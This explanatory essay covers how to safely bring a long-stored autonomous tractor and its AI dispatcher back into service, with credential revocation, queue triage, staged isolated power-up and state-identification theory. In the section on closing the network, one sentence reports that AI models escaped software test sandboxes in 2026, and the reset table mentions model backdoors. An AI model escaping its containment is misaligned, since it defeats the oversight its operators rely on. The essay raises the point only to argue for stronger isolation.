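AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program regularly writes a new plan for these records, and three independent copies of another program apply the plans. Before starting, each copy checks once that its plan is newer than the one in place. On 19 October, one copy passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. A second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The delayed copy then wrote its old plan over the new one, because its earlier check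 was now out of date. The second copy's clean-up deleted that old plan while it was in use, which left the service's main name with no addresses. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

They restored the records in a little over two and a half hours, but a backlog then caused further trouble. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its time-limited claims on many of them. It tried to renew all the claims, but there were so many that claims expired before it could finish, and each failure added work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managing computers, which emptied their queues. AWS then switched off the automation that applies the plans worldwide until it could fix the fault.

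A check made when the dispatcher loads its queue could go out of date in the same way, so the software should check each task again immediately before acting on it. The backlog is a good reason not to release a long queue all at once, even if every task in it is valid.

### Cancelling credentials at the issuing service

The tractor's buyer should first get the issuers to cancel the old credentials, before anyone switches the tractor on. Deleting them from its drive isn't enough, because they are still in the inspector's copies and may also be on a former employee's laptop. The dispatcher's own list of credentials may be incomplete, so the buyer should ask each service to cancel every credential it ever issued to the tractor, the dispatcher or the old operator's account.

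The buyer usually can't do this alone. The old depot owns the gate, and whoever is winding up the bankrupt firm may own the booking account. Both have good reason to help, since a stranger now owns a machine that may be able to open the gate. The buyer shouldn't try a credential to see whether it works, because a successful test would open somebody else's gate.

Each service should confirm the cancellation in writing. If a service later restores its database from an old backup, it should cancel the credentials again. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report in which a single-use credential reappeared after someone restored a snapshot of Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. If a service has closed or doesn't reply, the buyer should assume that its credentials still work and keep them off the tractor.

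Forgotten access seems to be common. The publisher O'Reilly cites a January 2026 survey in which 91% of 500 US security practitioners said that at least half of their privileged access was always on. In another survey, 76% of organisations did not fully govern or monitor software accounts, including those of AI agents. Both surveys come from companies that sell security products and benefit from alarming figures. Even so, a firm in its last weeks before bankruptcy probably didn't manage its access better than average.

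### Freezing the queue and checking five tasks

The examiner should next move every task out of the queue into a plain list that the dispatcher can't read, and install an empty queue on the tractor. Tasks can also survive in places such as a scheduler's list of repeating jobs or a folder of unsent messages. Other companies' servers may be holding messages to deliver as soon as the tractor reconnects, so the buyer should ask those companies to delete them.

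Somebody then compares each task with records that the dispatcher didn't write. Suppose that the invented tractor's queue contains five entries.

| Task | Status in the queue | What outside records show | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move trailer 14 to the wash bay | Pending | The leasing company took the trailer back 17 months ago | Discard |
| Book a haulage firm to collect trailer 22 | Approved, not yet done | The firm collected it on the dispatcher's last working day | Discard |
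| Cancel the Thursday booking for bay 6 | Done | The booking is still active | Discard, and tell the old depot |
| Open the north gate at 06:00 every weekday | Repeats, with no end date | The gate has a new owner | Discard |
| Take the tractor to the workshop because the left rear brake drags | Pending | No workshop has any record of the repair | Reapprove as a new job for a mechanic |

Two of the tasks have the wrong status. The dispatcher had booked the haulage firm but stopped before recording it, so resuming the task would have sent a second truck to collect a trailer that was no longer there. The dispatcher also recorded the cancellation but never sent it. The buyer has no authority over that booking and should leave it to the old depot.

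The brake task is the most valuable entry in the queue. The tractor's service log ends four months before storage, so the task may be the only surviving record of the fault. The mechanic needs to see it before the tractor moves, but the dispatcher shouldn't resume it, because that would send a tractor with a faulty brake to a workshop at the old depot.

Outside records sometimes won't show whether a task was done. If the haulage firm had also gone bankrupt, for example, the buyer might have no way to find out whether it had collected trailer 22. The buyer should then compare the harm from doing the job twice with the harm from never doing it. After 18 months, hardly anyone is still waiting for a trailer, so discarding the task is nearly always right. An unpaid invoice is different because the creditor may still want the money, so a person should contact them before anyone pays.

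Reapproving a task means assessing it as if it were new. The yard manager who approved the haulage booking no longer works there and had a particular trailer and day in mind. A new approval should record who gave it, what it covers and when it expires.

People should also read the old notes file carefully, since it may explain why the old operator stopped using the tractor, but the new dispatcher should start with an empty one. Someone can check any useful note and rewrite it in the new file with exact names and dates, such as "The north gate at the old depot stuck in January 2025", so that nobody thinks it refers to a gate somewhere else.

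### The clock, old addresses and new credentials

If the tractor's clock restarts at the date when its battery died, tasks and approvals that have since expired will appear current. Someone should set the clock from a trusted source at the first power-up, before the dispatcher starts. The queue and the scheduler must be empty before the clock is set, because a sudden jump of 18 months could trigger missed jobs. Ordinary software should also identify and remove expired tasks, since a language model may read the correct date and still carry them out.

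The addresses in the tractor's settings may now belong to someone else. A bankrupt firm stops paying for its internet domain names, and anyone can register them after they lapse. The new owner of a name could receive the tractor's reports or send it instructions. Cloud companies also reassign numerical addresses to new customers, and phone companies reassign phone numbers. The examiner should list every address and number in the copied files, find out who has each one today, and delete any that the buyer doesn't control or need.

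Addresses on a depot's internal network are easier to overlook, because many sites use the same ones. The gate controller at the old depot might have the same address as a refrigeration unit at the new one. Most devices would ignore a command they don't recognise, but the buyer shouldn't rely on that.

The buyer can then plan new credentials for the tractor. Each should work only at the new depot, allow only the actions the tractor's current job requires, and expire within days or weeks unless somebody renews it. A credential for reading bookings shouldn't also let the dispatcher change them. Once the dispatcher has permission to make bookings, ordinary software should give each task a fixed reference and save it before the first attempt, so that the booking system can detect repeated attempts. The booking system should also keep its own list of used approvals. The tractor needs none of these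 credentials for its first power-up, so nobody should load them yet.

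## Isolating the system for its first power-up

The buyer can learn some things about the tractor only with the power on, such as whether its cameras work and what its programs do when they start. The buyer can find these out by *isolating* the tractor, which means letting it run while preventing its actions from affecting people, property or other computers. This is necessary even after a good inspection. OSHA's technical manual on industrial robots cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many accidents happened during installation, testing, programming and maintenance rather than during normal operation.

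### Keeping the machine from moving

An *actuator* is a part that acts on the physical world, such as a motor, valve or brake. Disconnecting an actuator is the surest way to stop it from acting. If a mechanic unplugs the tractor's drive motor and steering motor, the software can send them any command without moving anything.

The standard on unexpected start-up published by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2018) covers movement caused by gravity, compressed springs and wind as well as by motors. The tractor should therefore stand on level concrete, with its driven wheels raised on stands that can bear its weight and its other wheels chocked. The air tanks should stay empty at first so that the springs hold the parking brakes on.

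People also need to keep their distance. Unlike an industrial arm, a tractor has no fixed reach, so the buyer has to estimate how far it could travel if it came off its stands. Suppose its top speed is 25 km/h, or 6.9 metres per second, and someone needs 1.5 seconds to press the emergency stop. The tractor covers about 10 metres in that time. If the brakes then slow it by 3 metres per second every second, it needs another 8 metres to stop. With brakes half as strong, it needs another 16, for a total of about 26 metres. A 30-metre exclusion zone would cover both cases. If the brakes fail completely, no distance is certain to be enough, so there should also be heavy concrete barriers in front of and behind the tractor.

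A current-limited power supply reduces the damage an electrical fault can do. If the computers and sensors need 12 amps at 24 volts, a 15-amp limit caps the power at 360 watts. A truck battery could push more than 1,000 amps through a short circuit and set the cable on fire. When the drive motor finally gets power, a 600-volt supply limited to 2 amps would provide at most 1.2 kilowatts, which is enough to turn raised wheels slowly. The tractor's own battery might deliver 150 kilowatts.

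The limit doesn't apply to energy already stored in the motor converter. A one-millifarad capacitor charged to 600 volts holds ½ × 0.001 × 600² = 180 joules, about as much energy as an 18 kg weight gains in falling one metre, so nobody should touch a wheel while the converter is live.

### An emergency stop outside the software

An emergency stop that relies on a program won't work if that program has crashed. The tractor needs a button on a long cable, held by someone outside the exclusion zone who has no other job. Pressing it should cut the supply to the motor converter and release the air that holds the parking brakes off, without relying on any computer. A break in the cable should have the same effect. The US Department of Energy's *OSH Technical Reference* (1993) calls for a way to shut off a robot's power from outside the area it can move in.

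Some emergency stops don't cut the power. The H1, made by Unitree, is a humanoid robot about as tall as an adult. According to the *Unitree H1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, Unitree's German distributor, pressing its emergency stop, a pair of buttons on the remote control, puts the robot into damping mode, in which its motors only resist movement and it sinks slowly to the ground. This seems to depend on the robot's own software to receive the command and change modes. Cutting the power would also be risky, because the manual warns that the robot falls if a battery runs out. The tractor is easier to stop safely because its brakes come on when it loses air pressure.

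Resetting an emergency stop can be dangerous too. A research robot at the University of Hertfordshire stops if it loses contact with its wireless emergency button. The university's *Releasing the emergency stop* warns that the robot may still have its last navigation goal and may set off towards it as soon as someone resets the stop. The operator should clear the goal before resetting the stop, by restarting the navigation program if there is any doubt.

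The buyer should test the button before relying on it. The *Pre-Use Assessment* from Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, requires this test before first use and after any modification. The test includes checking that the robot stops and that its brakes engage. The tractor's team can first test the button with a meter while the motor is disconnected, then repeat the test with the raised wheels turning slowly.

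### Closing the network

*When the sandbox isn't safe* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models got out of software test environments in 2026, so software isolation alone is weak. The mechanic should remove the tractor's modem, SIM card, Wi-Fi module and tracking unit rather than turn them off in a menu. If a radio is soldered to a board that the tractor needs, the mechanic has to cut the radio's power line or run the test inside a shielded enclosure.

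Without a network, however, the dispatcher may only report errors. The tractor's remaining network cable can go to a test computer that has no other connection and runs simulated versions of the booking system, the gate and the clock service. The simulated services should sometimes accept a request, sometimes refuse it and sometimes not reply, because a dispatcher that behaves well when a booking succeeds might send the same request 500 times when it gets no answer.

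A separate recorder should keep everything the tractor tries to send. A *network tap*, which copies the traffic on a cable, can feed the recorder through a one-way link so that nothing on the tractor can alter the record. For encrypted messages, the tap captures little more than the address, time and size, so the simulated services also need to log the contents. These services will probably need test certificates before the tractor's software will connect to them, and the examiner must remove the certificates afterwards.

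The simulated directory service should return the test computer's address for every lookup and log each name the tractor looks up. The log can reveal old addresses that the examiner missed on the copied drive. If a message did get out, it could do little harm because the old credentials have been cancelled and no new ones loaded.

### How an industrial arm restarts

Robot makers have long separated turning on a machine's computer from letting the machine move. After a safety fault, a Universal Robots arm shuts off its power. Universal Robots' *Stop recovery* gives the steps for bringing it back:

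1. The operator closes the warning message and restarts the safety system.
2. The operator turns on the arm's power. The arm boots and then goes idle, with its brakes still on.
3. The operator releases the brakes. The robot now reports that it is "running", although no program is.
4. The operator starts the program, which begins again from the beginning.

The arm also starts its program from the beginning after an emergency stop. After a *protective stop*, which the controller triggers when the robot gets too close to a limit, the program continues from where it stopped. The operator gives the same "play" command in all these cases, so they need to know why the arm stopped before giving it.

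Restarting from the beginning makes the program's first instruction predictable, but it doesn't return anything in the room to its starting position. The arm may still be holding a part from the interrupted job, or a clamp that was open when the program last began may now be in the way of the arm's first movement. Someone has to check the arm's position and surroundings before step 4.

In *First Boot*, Universal Robots' instructions for a new arm, the user presses the emergency stop before switching on the control box, so the computer can start but the arm can't. The user later releases the stop, steps out of the arm's reach and turns on its power with the brakes locked. Before unlocking them, the user checks the carried weight entered in the arm's settings, because a wrong setting can make the arm dangerous. Even a correctly configured arm moves slightly as its brakes release.

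Software can undo this separation. ROS is a widely used set of free robotics software, and its *Robot state helper* describes a helper program for these arms that can turn on the power, release the brakes and restart the robot's program in response to a single request. ROS starts this helper by default. It is convenient on a production line, but the owner of a dormant robot should disable any such helper before the first power-up.

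### The order of power-up and the abort criteria

The tractor can follow the same order, with extra stages for its sensors and AI models. An *abort criterion* is a condition, written down in advance, that requires the startup to stop. The figures below are examples, and the actual values should come from the manufacturer's documents where these exist.

| Stage | What gets power | What to record | Abort if |
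|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control electronics | Battery controller, safety controller and main computer, with both AI models disabled | Current every second; boot messages; software versions; temperatures | Current is more than 20% above the expected value; anything smokes or keeps heating up; a disabled program starts |
| 2. Sensors | Cameras, lidar, pressure and wheel-speed sensors | Each reading beside one from a trusted instrument | A steering or brake sensor is silent or wrong by more than 5% |
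| 3. Models | The driving model, then the dispatcher, with outputs going only to the recorder | Every input, output and message, with the time | Either one orders a movement or booking with no task to do; the recorder stops |
| 4. Actuators | Brakes, then steering, then the drive motor | Each command, the movement that followed, the current and the stopping time | Anything moves without a command, in the wrong direction or after the command ends; the emergency stop fails |

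Two more abort criteria apply at every stage: a person enters the exclusion zone, or the tractor tries to contact an address that isn't on the test list.

The control electronics come first because the later measurements depend on them. The sensors must work before the models start, since a driving model that receives blank images will produce meaningless outputs. Actuator power comes last so that mistakes in the first three stages appear only in a log, without moving the system. Stage 3 is a stationary first test of shadow operation, in which a controller runs on live inputs while its outputs are recorded but not carried out.

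In stage 1, the technician should also save a checksum of the safety settings. OSHA recommends checksums as a quick way to check whether anyone has changed the settings since the last inspection. In stage 2, nobody should clean or adjust a sensor while the machine could move. OSHA's manual describes an accident in which a worker wiped a reflector used by a robot's light sensor. The sensor began working again, and the robot resumed its path and hit the worker.

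Schneider Electric recommends limiting the motors' torque and running the first tests at reduced speed, which suits stage 4. OSHA's manual limits a robot arm to 250 mm per second while someone programs it from within its reach. At that speed, a tractor wheel one metre across turns about five times a minute, slowly enough for a camera to show its direction. The converter's capacitors need their half hour of re-forming before the motor turns.

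Whoever watches the instruments should be able to stop the test without asking the manager. OSHA lists time pressure among the causes of robot accidents, because people rushing to resume work skip steps. After an abort, the technician switches everything off and saves the record, and nobody tries again until someone has explained what happened.

### Two humanoids that thrashed on their cranes

Hanging a robot in the air to keep it from doing harm seems to have caused violent movement at least twice in 2025. In July, a Unitree humanoid belonging to REK, an American robot-fighting company, began flailing its arms and legs while it hung from a small crane. The crane fell over and narrowly missed the people nearby, according to *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025). REK's Cix Liv blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't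 touching the ground" (Futurism, *I'm so sorry*).

A *policy* here is a learned controller that converts sensor readings into joint movements. A full-body policy keeps a robot upright by making its feet push against the floor. When the feet are in the air, these movements no longer correct the robot's tilt, so the tilt remains and the policy keeps commanding corrections. This fits Liv's explanation, but nobody has published the robot's logs. Ngo notes that nobody had independently verified the video and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Reports also disagree about the model, which Ngo calls an H1 and Futurism believes was the smaller G1.

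In a separate incident that May, an H1 thrashed while hanging from a crane in a Chinese factory, close to two technicians. Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic*, citing unnamed engineers and experts, attributes this to balance software that didn't account for the tether. The robot's sensors registered the tether's pull as a constant fall, and each correction led to a stronger one. heise online's *Malfunction* suggests a probable error in the code and a test area that hadn't been made safe enough. The tether explanation is the best available for May and is similar to Liv's account of July, but neither is established.

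Tethering a robot is normal practice. In *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), researchers kept a G1 robot attached to a gantry while a learned policy controlled it, after checking every motion in simulation. The policy sent 50 commands a second, or 100 in the two seconds a person might take to reach a switch.

The timing of the balance software matters. In MYBOTSHOP's procedure, the H1 hangs from a frame while it powers up, goes into damping mode and then moves slowly into a ready position. The operator lowers it until its feet touch the ground and it is stable, then starts the mode in which it balances and walks, and removes the rope last. Robot maker Fourier similarly has the operator wait until its humanoid is standing firmly before the learned policy takes over.

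The tractor could have a similar problem in stage 4. If its driving model controlled the raised wheels, it might command forward motion, detect from the lidar that nothing was getting closer, and increase the power until the wheels were spinning at full speed. A technician should therefore disconnect the model and send small, fixed commands to the wheels from a laptop. The driving model should control the motor only when the wheels are on the ground, in a later test with its own precautions.

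### Telling a real fault from a false one

Isolation can also produce false alarms. AgiBot's *Custom Motion Control Development and Deployment Guide* warns that one of the company's humanoids may wrongly report a low battery when a developer shuts down the program that communicates with its motors. The tractor may report a motor failure because the motor is unplugged, or a positioning failure because the tractor is in a shielded building. If the current limit is set too low, the computer could restart every time the lidar switches on and appear to be faulty.

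A motionless machine can still be receiving commands, which a technician could easily overlook. The H1's built-in motion program starts automatically with the robot and keeps sending commands to move at zero speed, even if nobody touches the remote control. If a developer's program also sends commands, the two can conflict and make the robot jitter. Before sending test commands to the tractor's steering, the technician should check the recorder for commands from any other source.

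Some alarms may be real faults rather than side effects of the test. After 18 months in a yard, for example, the battery may well be low. The technician can usually check an alarm by measuring the battery directly, or by simulating the missing part and seeing whether the alarm clears. An electrical dummy load may be enough to simulate an unplugged motor. The technician should treat any unexplained alarm as a real fault.

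### Whether an isolated test is worth running

A pass may mean little, because a tractor on stands, connected to an imitation booking system, is very unlike a working tractor. The test includes no rain, no heavy trailer and nobody stepping out from behind a truck. As with the valves in the stored Boeing 737s, a brake could work on a raised wheel and then fail under load. A pass could even make things worse if the manager takes it as a reason to skip the harder tests.

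The isolated test only has to find gross faults, such as a short circuit or a motor that starts without a command, before they can hurt anyone. Suppose a tractor has an 8% chance of a gross fault and a separate 5% chance of a subtle one that appears only in traffic. If the test finds 90% of gross faults and no subtle ones, a pass lowers the chance of a gross fault to about 0.9% and leaves the chance of a subtle one at 5%. The tractor still isn't fit to work among people, but it is much safer to use in the wider tests that could find the subtle fault.

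Suppose the recorder on the invented tractor logs a request for the old depot's server 40 seconds into stage 1. Both AI models are disabled, so neither can have sent it. The technician aborts the test, and the examiner traces the request to a small program inside the battery controller. The program reports the charge level at every start, and it wasn't on the copied drive. The maker supplies a version without the old address.

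The second attempt stops at stage 4, when the technician sends a command to steer five degrees to the right and the wheels turn left. Someone had refitted the steering motor's connector the wrong way round, perhaps while looking for parts to sell. The repair takes an afternoon and a new connector. If the vehicle had been driving in the yard instead of raised on stands, each correction from the driving model would have steered it further in the wrong direction.

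## Finding out the state, or forcing a known one

After the isolated test, the tractor's electronics work, but the states of several parts may still be unknown. For example, the steering could be at any angle, and the brake controller could be in any of its operating modes. The technician can find out a part's state by sending commands and watching the responses until only one possibility is left, or force a known state by sending commands that leave the part in the same state wherever it started.

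In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore published a method for identifying a machine's state from the outside. The theory that followed deals with *finite-state machines*, which have a fixed list of possible states. Each command produces an output and either moves the machine to another state or leaves its state unchanged. The owner has a table of the output and next state for every combination of state and command, but doesn't know which state the machine is in.

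Sandberg (2005), in *Homing and Synchronizing Sequences*, defines a *homing sequence* as a list of commands whose outputs reveal the final state. A *synchronising sequence* leads to the same final state from every starting state, so the outputs aren't needed. Factories use this idea to turn parts the right way round without sensors. Two walls squeeze a part from a series of directions until it can only be in one orientation.

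### A machine with three states

Suppose a machine has states 0, 1 and 2 and accepts two commands.

| Command | From state 0 | From state 1 | From state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Moves to 1 | Moves to 2 | Moves to 0 |
| b | Moves to 1 | Stays in 1 | Stays in 2 |

The sequence b, a, a, b is synchronising:

| Command sent | Possible states afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0, 1, 2 |
| b | 1, 2 |
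| a | 2, 0 |
| a | 0, 1 |
| b | 1 |

Only b reduces the number of possible states, because it takes both 0 and 1 to 1. The two a's move the remaining possible states to 0 and 1, which b then merges. No shorter sequence works.

Now suppose a light flashes whenever command a takes the machine from state 2 to state 0. Sending the command twice is then a homing sequence. If the light flashes the first time, the machine ends in 1. If it flashes the second time, the machine ends in 0, and if it doesn't flash at all, the machine ends in 2. An operator who sees a flash after the first command can stop there, because the machine must be in 0. In Moore's method, the operator likewise chooses each command after seeing the earlier outputs.

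A homing sequence doesn't always reveal where the machine started. The sequence b, a is also homing, but if the light stays off, the machine ends in state 2 and could have started in state 0 or 1. An owner who wants to know how the machine stopped should look for evidence before sending any commands.

A synchronising sequence exists if and only if every pair of states has some sequence that takes both to the same state. If the machine accepted only a, it would have no synchronising sequence, because a never merges any two of the three states. It would still have a homing sequence because of the light. For a homing sequence to exist, every pair of states needs a sequence that either merges them or makes them produce different outputs.

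### How long the sequences are

If any two states of a machine can be told apart by their outputs, it has a homing sequence of at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 commands, where *n* is the number of states. Some machines need that many. For synchronising sequences, Ján Černý conjectured in 1964 that (*n* − 1)² commands are always enough if a sequence exists. The three-state example above needs exactly (3 − 1)² = 4. *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* (Fernau and Rystsov, 2026) still describes the conjecture as open. *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026) gives the best proved limit as about 0.1654*n*³ for large machines. A computer can quickly check whether a synchronising sequence exists, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest one.

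Ten on/off switches have 1,024 possible combinations, so the limit for a homing sequence is 523,776 commands, which would take about six days at one per second. But if the switches are independent and each has an "off" command, ten commands force them all into a known state. Fernau and Rystsov prove more generally that if two machines run side by side without affecting each other, the shortest sequence that synchronises both is no longer than their separate shortest sequences combined. This is because once a machine is in a known state, later commands can only move it to another known state. A dormant system is therefore worth dividing into parts that don't interact, which can be dealt with one at a time.

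All of these results assume that the machine follows its table, but a machine with a relay rusted shut does not. A synchronising sequence works without anyone observing the outputs, so it gives no warning of such a fault. The technician should still check the final state.

Delays also make responses harder to interpret. If a valve takes two seconds to report its position, a technician who sends a command every second may match the report to the wrong command. *Studying homing and synchronizing sequences for Timed Finite State Machines* (2025) examines how far the usual results hold for machines with delayed outputs. For a one-off restart, it is simpler to wait for each response before sending the next command.

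### When a command is dangerous in one of the states

Suppose the move from 2 to 0 swings a loading arm across a walkway. The sequence b, a, a, b makes that move exactly once from every starting state, so an operator who uses it to make the machine safe will swing the arm. Every command in a sequence must be safe in every state the machine might be in at that point.

On this machine, no sequence of commands that meets that condition leaves the operator certain of the state. The operator can safely send b, which leaves states 1 and 2 possible, but then sending a might swing the arm. The light doesn't help, because it flashes only when the arm is already moving.

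Looking at the machine replaces four commands, one of them dangerous, with at most one safe command. If the operator sees that the machine is in state 2, its state is known and no command is needed. If the operator can see only that it isn't in state 2, a single b forces it into state 1 without moving the arm.

For a small machine, a computer can search for a safe sequence. It starts with the set of all possible states and rules out any command that is dangerous in even one of them. For each remaining command, it works out which states would be possible after each output. It repeats this with each resulting set until every branch ends in a single state. A machine with 10 states has 1,023 possible sets, but one with 40 has about a trillion. If the search finds no safe sequence, somebody has to measure something or change the hardware, for example by removing the arm.

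The technician can force the tractor's steering into a known position by turning it slowly to the left until it reaches the end of its travel, which is at the same angle wherever the steering started. With the wheels raised and the motor's torque limited, this is safe from any starting angle. The method would have failed before the mechanic repaired the reversed connector, because a command to turn left would have taken the wheels to the right-hand stop.

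### Learning a machine that has no reset

The owner of an abandoned machine may not have the table either. To reconstruct it, someone has to send commands and record the outputs. Ideally, each experiment would begin from the same state, but if the machine has no reset, each one begins in whatever state the last one ended.

Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, found a substitute for the reset. Their method builds a homing sequence for the unknown machine as it runs. If a homing sequence produces the same outputs twice, it has left the machine in the same state both times, so the learner can compare the experiments that follow. If the same experiment then gives different results, the sequence wasn't homing, and the learner lengthens it. The method also needs a way to detect when the reconstructed table is wrong.

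Rivest and Schapire's method involves sending commands before anyone knows what they do, so an operator shouldn't use it on a live machine. It suits a small brake controller that a technician has removed from the tractor and connected to simulated valves. It isn't necessary for software that runs from a copied drive, because the examiner can restore the copy before each experiment.

### Systems that return to correct behaviour by themselves

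Some systems can recover from an unknown state without outside help. In *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, Dijkstra (1974) calls a system *self-stabilising* if it always reaches a correct state after a finite number of moves, regardless of its starting state or the order of the moves.

In one of his designs, machines stand in a ring and take turns. Suppose that three tractors share a narrow gate and only the one whose turn it is may drive through. Each tractor stores a number from 0 to 2 and can read the number of the tractor to its left in the ring. The rules are:

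- It is the first tractor's turn when its number equals its left neighbour's. It ends its turn by adding 1 to its number, going from 2 back to 0.
- It is any other tractor's turn when its number differs from its left neighbour's. It ends its turn by copying that number.

In a correct state, it is exactly one tractor's turn. Suppose that a power cut scrambles the numbers to 0, 1 and 0. The first tractor's left neighbour is the third, which has the same number, so it is the first tractor's turn. By the other rule, it is also the second and third tractors' turn. If the first tractor moves next, the numbers become 1, 1 and 0, and it is only the third tractor's turn. If the second or third moves instead, it is again only one tractor's turn. From then on, the turn passes round the ring.

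Dijkstra had heard that two computers sharing a communication channel were using this design within weeks of its discovery. He left open whether self-stabilisation would make a good starting procedure. A dormant system restarted this way can be unsafe before it settles. With the numbers at 0, 1 and 0, for example, all three tractors have permission to enter the gate. Dijkstra's proof also assumes that the machines move one at a time, but three real tractors might set off together. The owner should keep them parked until the numbers have settled and somebody has checked that the gate is empty.

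### Why these methods don't scale to a learned controller

A homing or synchronising sequence requires a complete table, and nobody can write one for the tractor's AI models. The number of possible contents of just one megabyte of working memory has more than two million digits. Even with a complete table, the sequence could fail on a language model such as the dispatcher, which usually generates text partly at random, so the same command in the same state can lead to different results.

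Self-stabilisation needs a precise definition of a correct state and a proof that the system always reaches one, but it doesn't need a list of every state. Dijkstra could define correctness by counting turns. Nobody has an equally precise definition for a driving model in a busy yard, let alone a proof that the model will return to a correct state after misreading a shadow.

These methods are still useful for the simpler machinery around the models. An engineer can list every state of the brake controller and prove that one command takes it from any of them to "stopped". That command should work whatever the driving model is doing.

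### What a reset clears

A reset is a synchronising sequence with only one command. In practice, it forces only part of a system into a known state.

| Action | What it clears | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the dispatcher program | The dispatcher's working memory | Its notes, queue and model; every other program |
| Cut all power to the computer, including backup batteries | The computer's working memory | Everything on the drive; the positions of wheels and valves |
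| Restore factory settings | Usually the settings and the user's files | Possibly a retrained model; software inside the cameras and battery controller |
| Erase the drive and install a signed release | All the old software and models on the drive | Software inside other components; credentials that other services still accept |

A computer can lose power unintentionally, as Galaxy 15's did when its battery ran down. Whatever the cause, the program loads the same model from the drive when it restarts. If the model failed to detect people in the rain before the reset, it will still fail afterward, and any backdoor will still be there. The reset removes only temporary information, such as the last few seconds of camera images, and loading a checkpoint afterward may restore some of it.

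A reset is still useful for testing. If the technician resets the driving model before each test and plays the same recording, leftover memory from the previous test can't cause a difference in its outputs.

### How a false estimate destroyed Hitomi

Position and speed don't fit neatly into a list of states, and a machine usually has to estimate them. *State estimation* means calculating a system's state from several imperfect measurements. In March 2016, a wrong estimate led to the loss of Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray observatory in orbit. It had cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*

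The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from the Japanese space agency JAXA, reconstructs what happened. Hitomi used gyroscopes to measure how fast it was turning and a star tracker to measure which way it was pointing. Small gyroscope errors add up, so an error of 0.01 degrees per second puts the calculated direction off by 0.1 degrees after ten seconds. The software used the star tracker's readings to estimate the gyroscopes' error and subtract it.

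Early on 26 March, Japanese time, Hitomi turned towards a new target while it was passing out of contact with its main ground station. The failure then developed in six steps:

1. At about 04:10, the star tracker came back into use after the Earth had blocked its view, and the software restarted its estimate. The designers had tuned the software to settle quickly and leave more time for observing. The price was a large error for a short time after each restart.
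2. The star tracker stopped tracking again almost at once, probably because it had found too few bright stars. With no new readings to correct it, the estimated gyroscope error stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. The software therefore calculated that Hitomi was rotating when it wasn't.
3. By about 04:14, the star tracker was working again. But at 21.7 degrees per hour, the calculated direction is wrong by more than one degree in under three minutes, and the software rejected any reading that differed from its estimate by more than one degree. It went on rejecting the correct readings.
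4. To stop the rotation that didn't exist, the software used the reaction wheels, which made Hitomi rotate for real. By the last contact, which began at 09:52, its solar panels were facing well away from the Sun.
5. Electromagnets should have kept the wheels from building up too much momentum, but they depended on the same wrong estimate. Soon after 10:04, the wheels reached their limit and Hitomi switched to a safe mode that used thrusters.
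6. The thruster settings were wrong, so the thrusters made Hitomi spin faster. About half an hour later, its solar panels and the boom that carried some of its instruments broke off.

Hitomi was out of contact during most of these steps, so JAXA had to infer some of them from later telemetry and simulations. For example, JAXA inferred the brief loss of tracking in step 2, but the stuck value of 21.7 appears in the telemetry.

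The thruster settings had been on board since 28 February. Extending the boom had changed how Hitomi's mass was distributed, so a support company calculated new settings. The operator who copied the numbers by hand from one program to another had never done the job before and didn't know that some of them needed their minus signs removed. Neither program had a manual. A colleague was supposed to test the settings in a simulator but misunderstood a spoken request, and JAXA didn't notice that the test hadn't been done. The attempted corrections made the error worse, as with the tractor's reversed steering.

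Hitomi had a sun sensor that could have revealed the false rotation hours earlier. The designers chose not to use it to detect a wrong orientation, because its accurate field of view was narrower than the range of angles in normal use. They feared that it would put Hitomi into safe mode unnecessarily and waste observing time. Instead, the software worked out where the Sun should be from its own estimate of Hitomi's orientation, so the check could not reveal an error in that estimate.

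People on the ground could have caught the error too. Stations in Spain and Australia contacted Hitomi three times that morning, and its telemetry showed low power and unusual temperatures. But the stations were only measuring its orbit, and nobody was monitoring the telemetry.

The designers made the software reject star tracker readings that disagreed with its estimate because star trackers sometimes give false readings. Their mistake was to let the software keep acting on the estimate for hours while the disagreement continued. JAXA now recommends that spacecraft that lose their star tracker data use direct measurements, such as sun sensor output or solar panel power, to detect a wrong orientation and switch to safe mode.

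A dormant system needs a stricter rule because its estimates may rest on old maps and sensors that have drifted. It should not move any actuator based on an estimate until a sensor not used to produce that estimate has confirmed it. This rule will cause some unnecessary stops, which would have reduced Hitomi's observing time but would delay a parked tractor by only a few minutes.

### Checking the tractor's position and brakes

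Like Hitomi, the tractor could respond to a rotation that isn't happening. If its gyroscope has developed an error of half a degree per second in storage, the software will calculate after one minute that the stationary tractor has turned 30 degrees, and may steer to correct it. A tractor with chocked wheels isn't turning, so any rotation the gyroscope reports is an error. The technician can record the error for ten minutes and then correct for it or replace the gyroscope.

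The software's saved position is still at the old depot. The technician should delete it and install a map of the new depot. A forklift can then tow the tractor, with its drive and steering motors disconnected, to a painted mark whose position a surveyor has measured. The technician enters that position and the direction the tractor is facing.

Next, the forklift tows the tractor 200 metres, measured by tape, and the technician compares this with the distance the software calculates from the wheels' rotation. After 18 months, soft tyres might have an effective radius 3% smaller than the software assumes. The software would then overestimate the distance by about 6 metres, enough to put the tractor in the wrong loading bay.

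The lidar can help by matching what it detects to the map, but a row of identical bays may produce a convincing match in the wrong place. A satellite receiver is an independent check if the software doesn't already use it for the estimate. The receiver's errors may be several metres near tall buildings, so the technician should test it at several surveyed marks.

If the two positions differ by more than, say, half a metre for two seconds, the safety controller should stop the tractor without trying to decide which position is right. Hitomi had no brakes and had to keep controlling its orientation, but the tractor can stand in the yard until someone comes out to measure its position.

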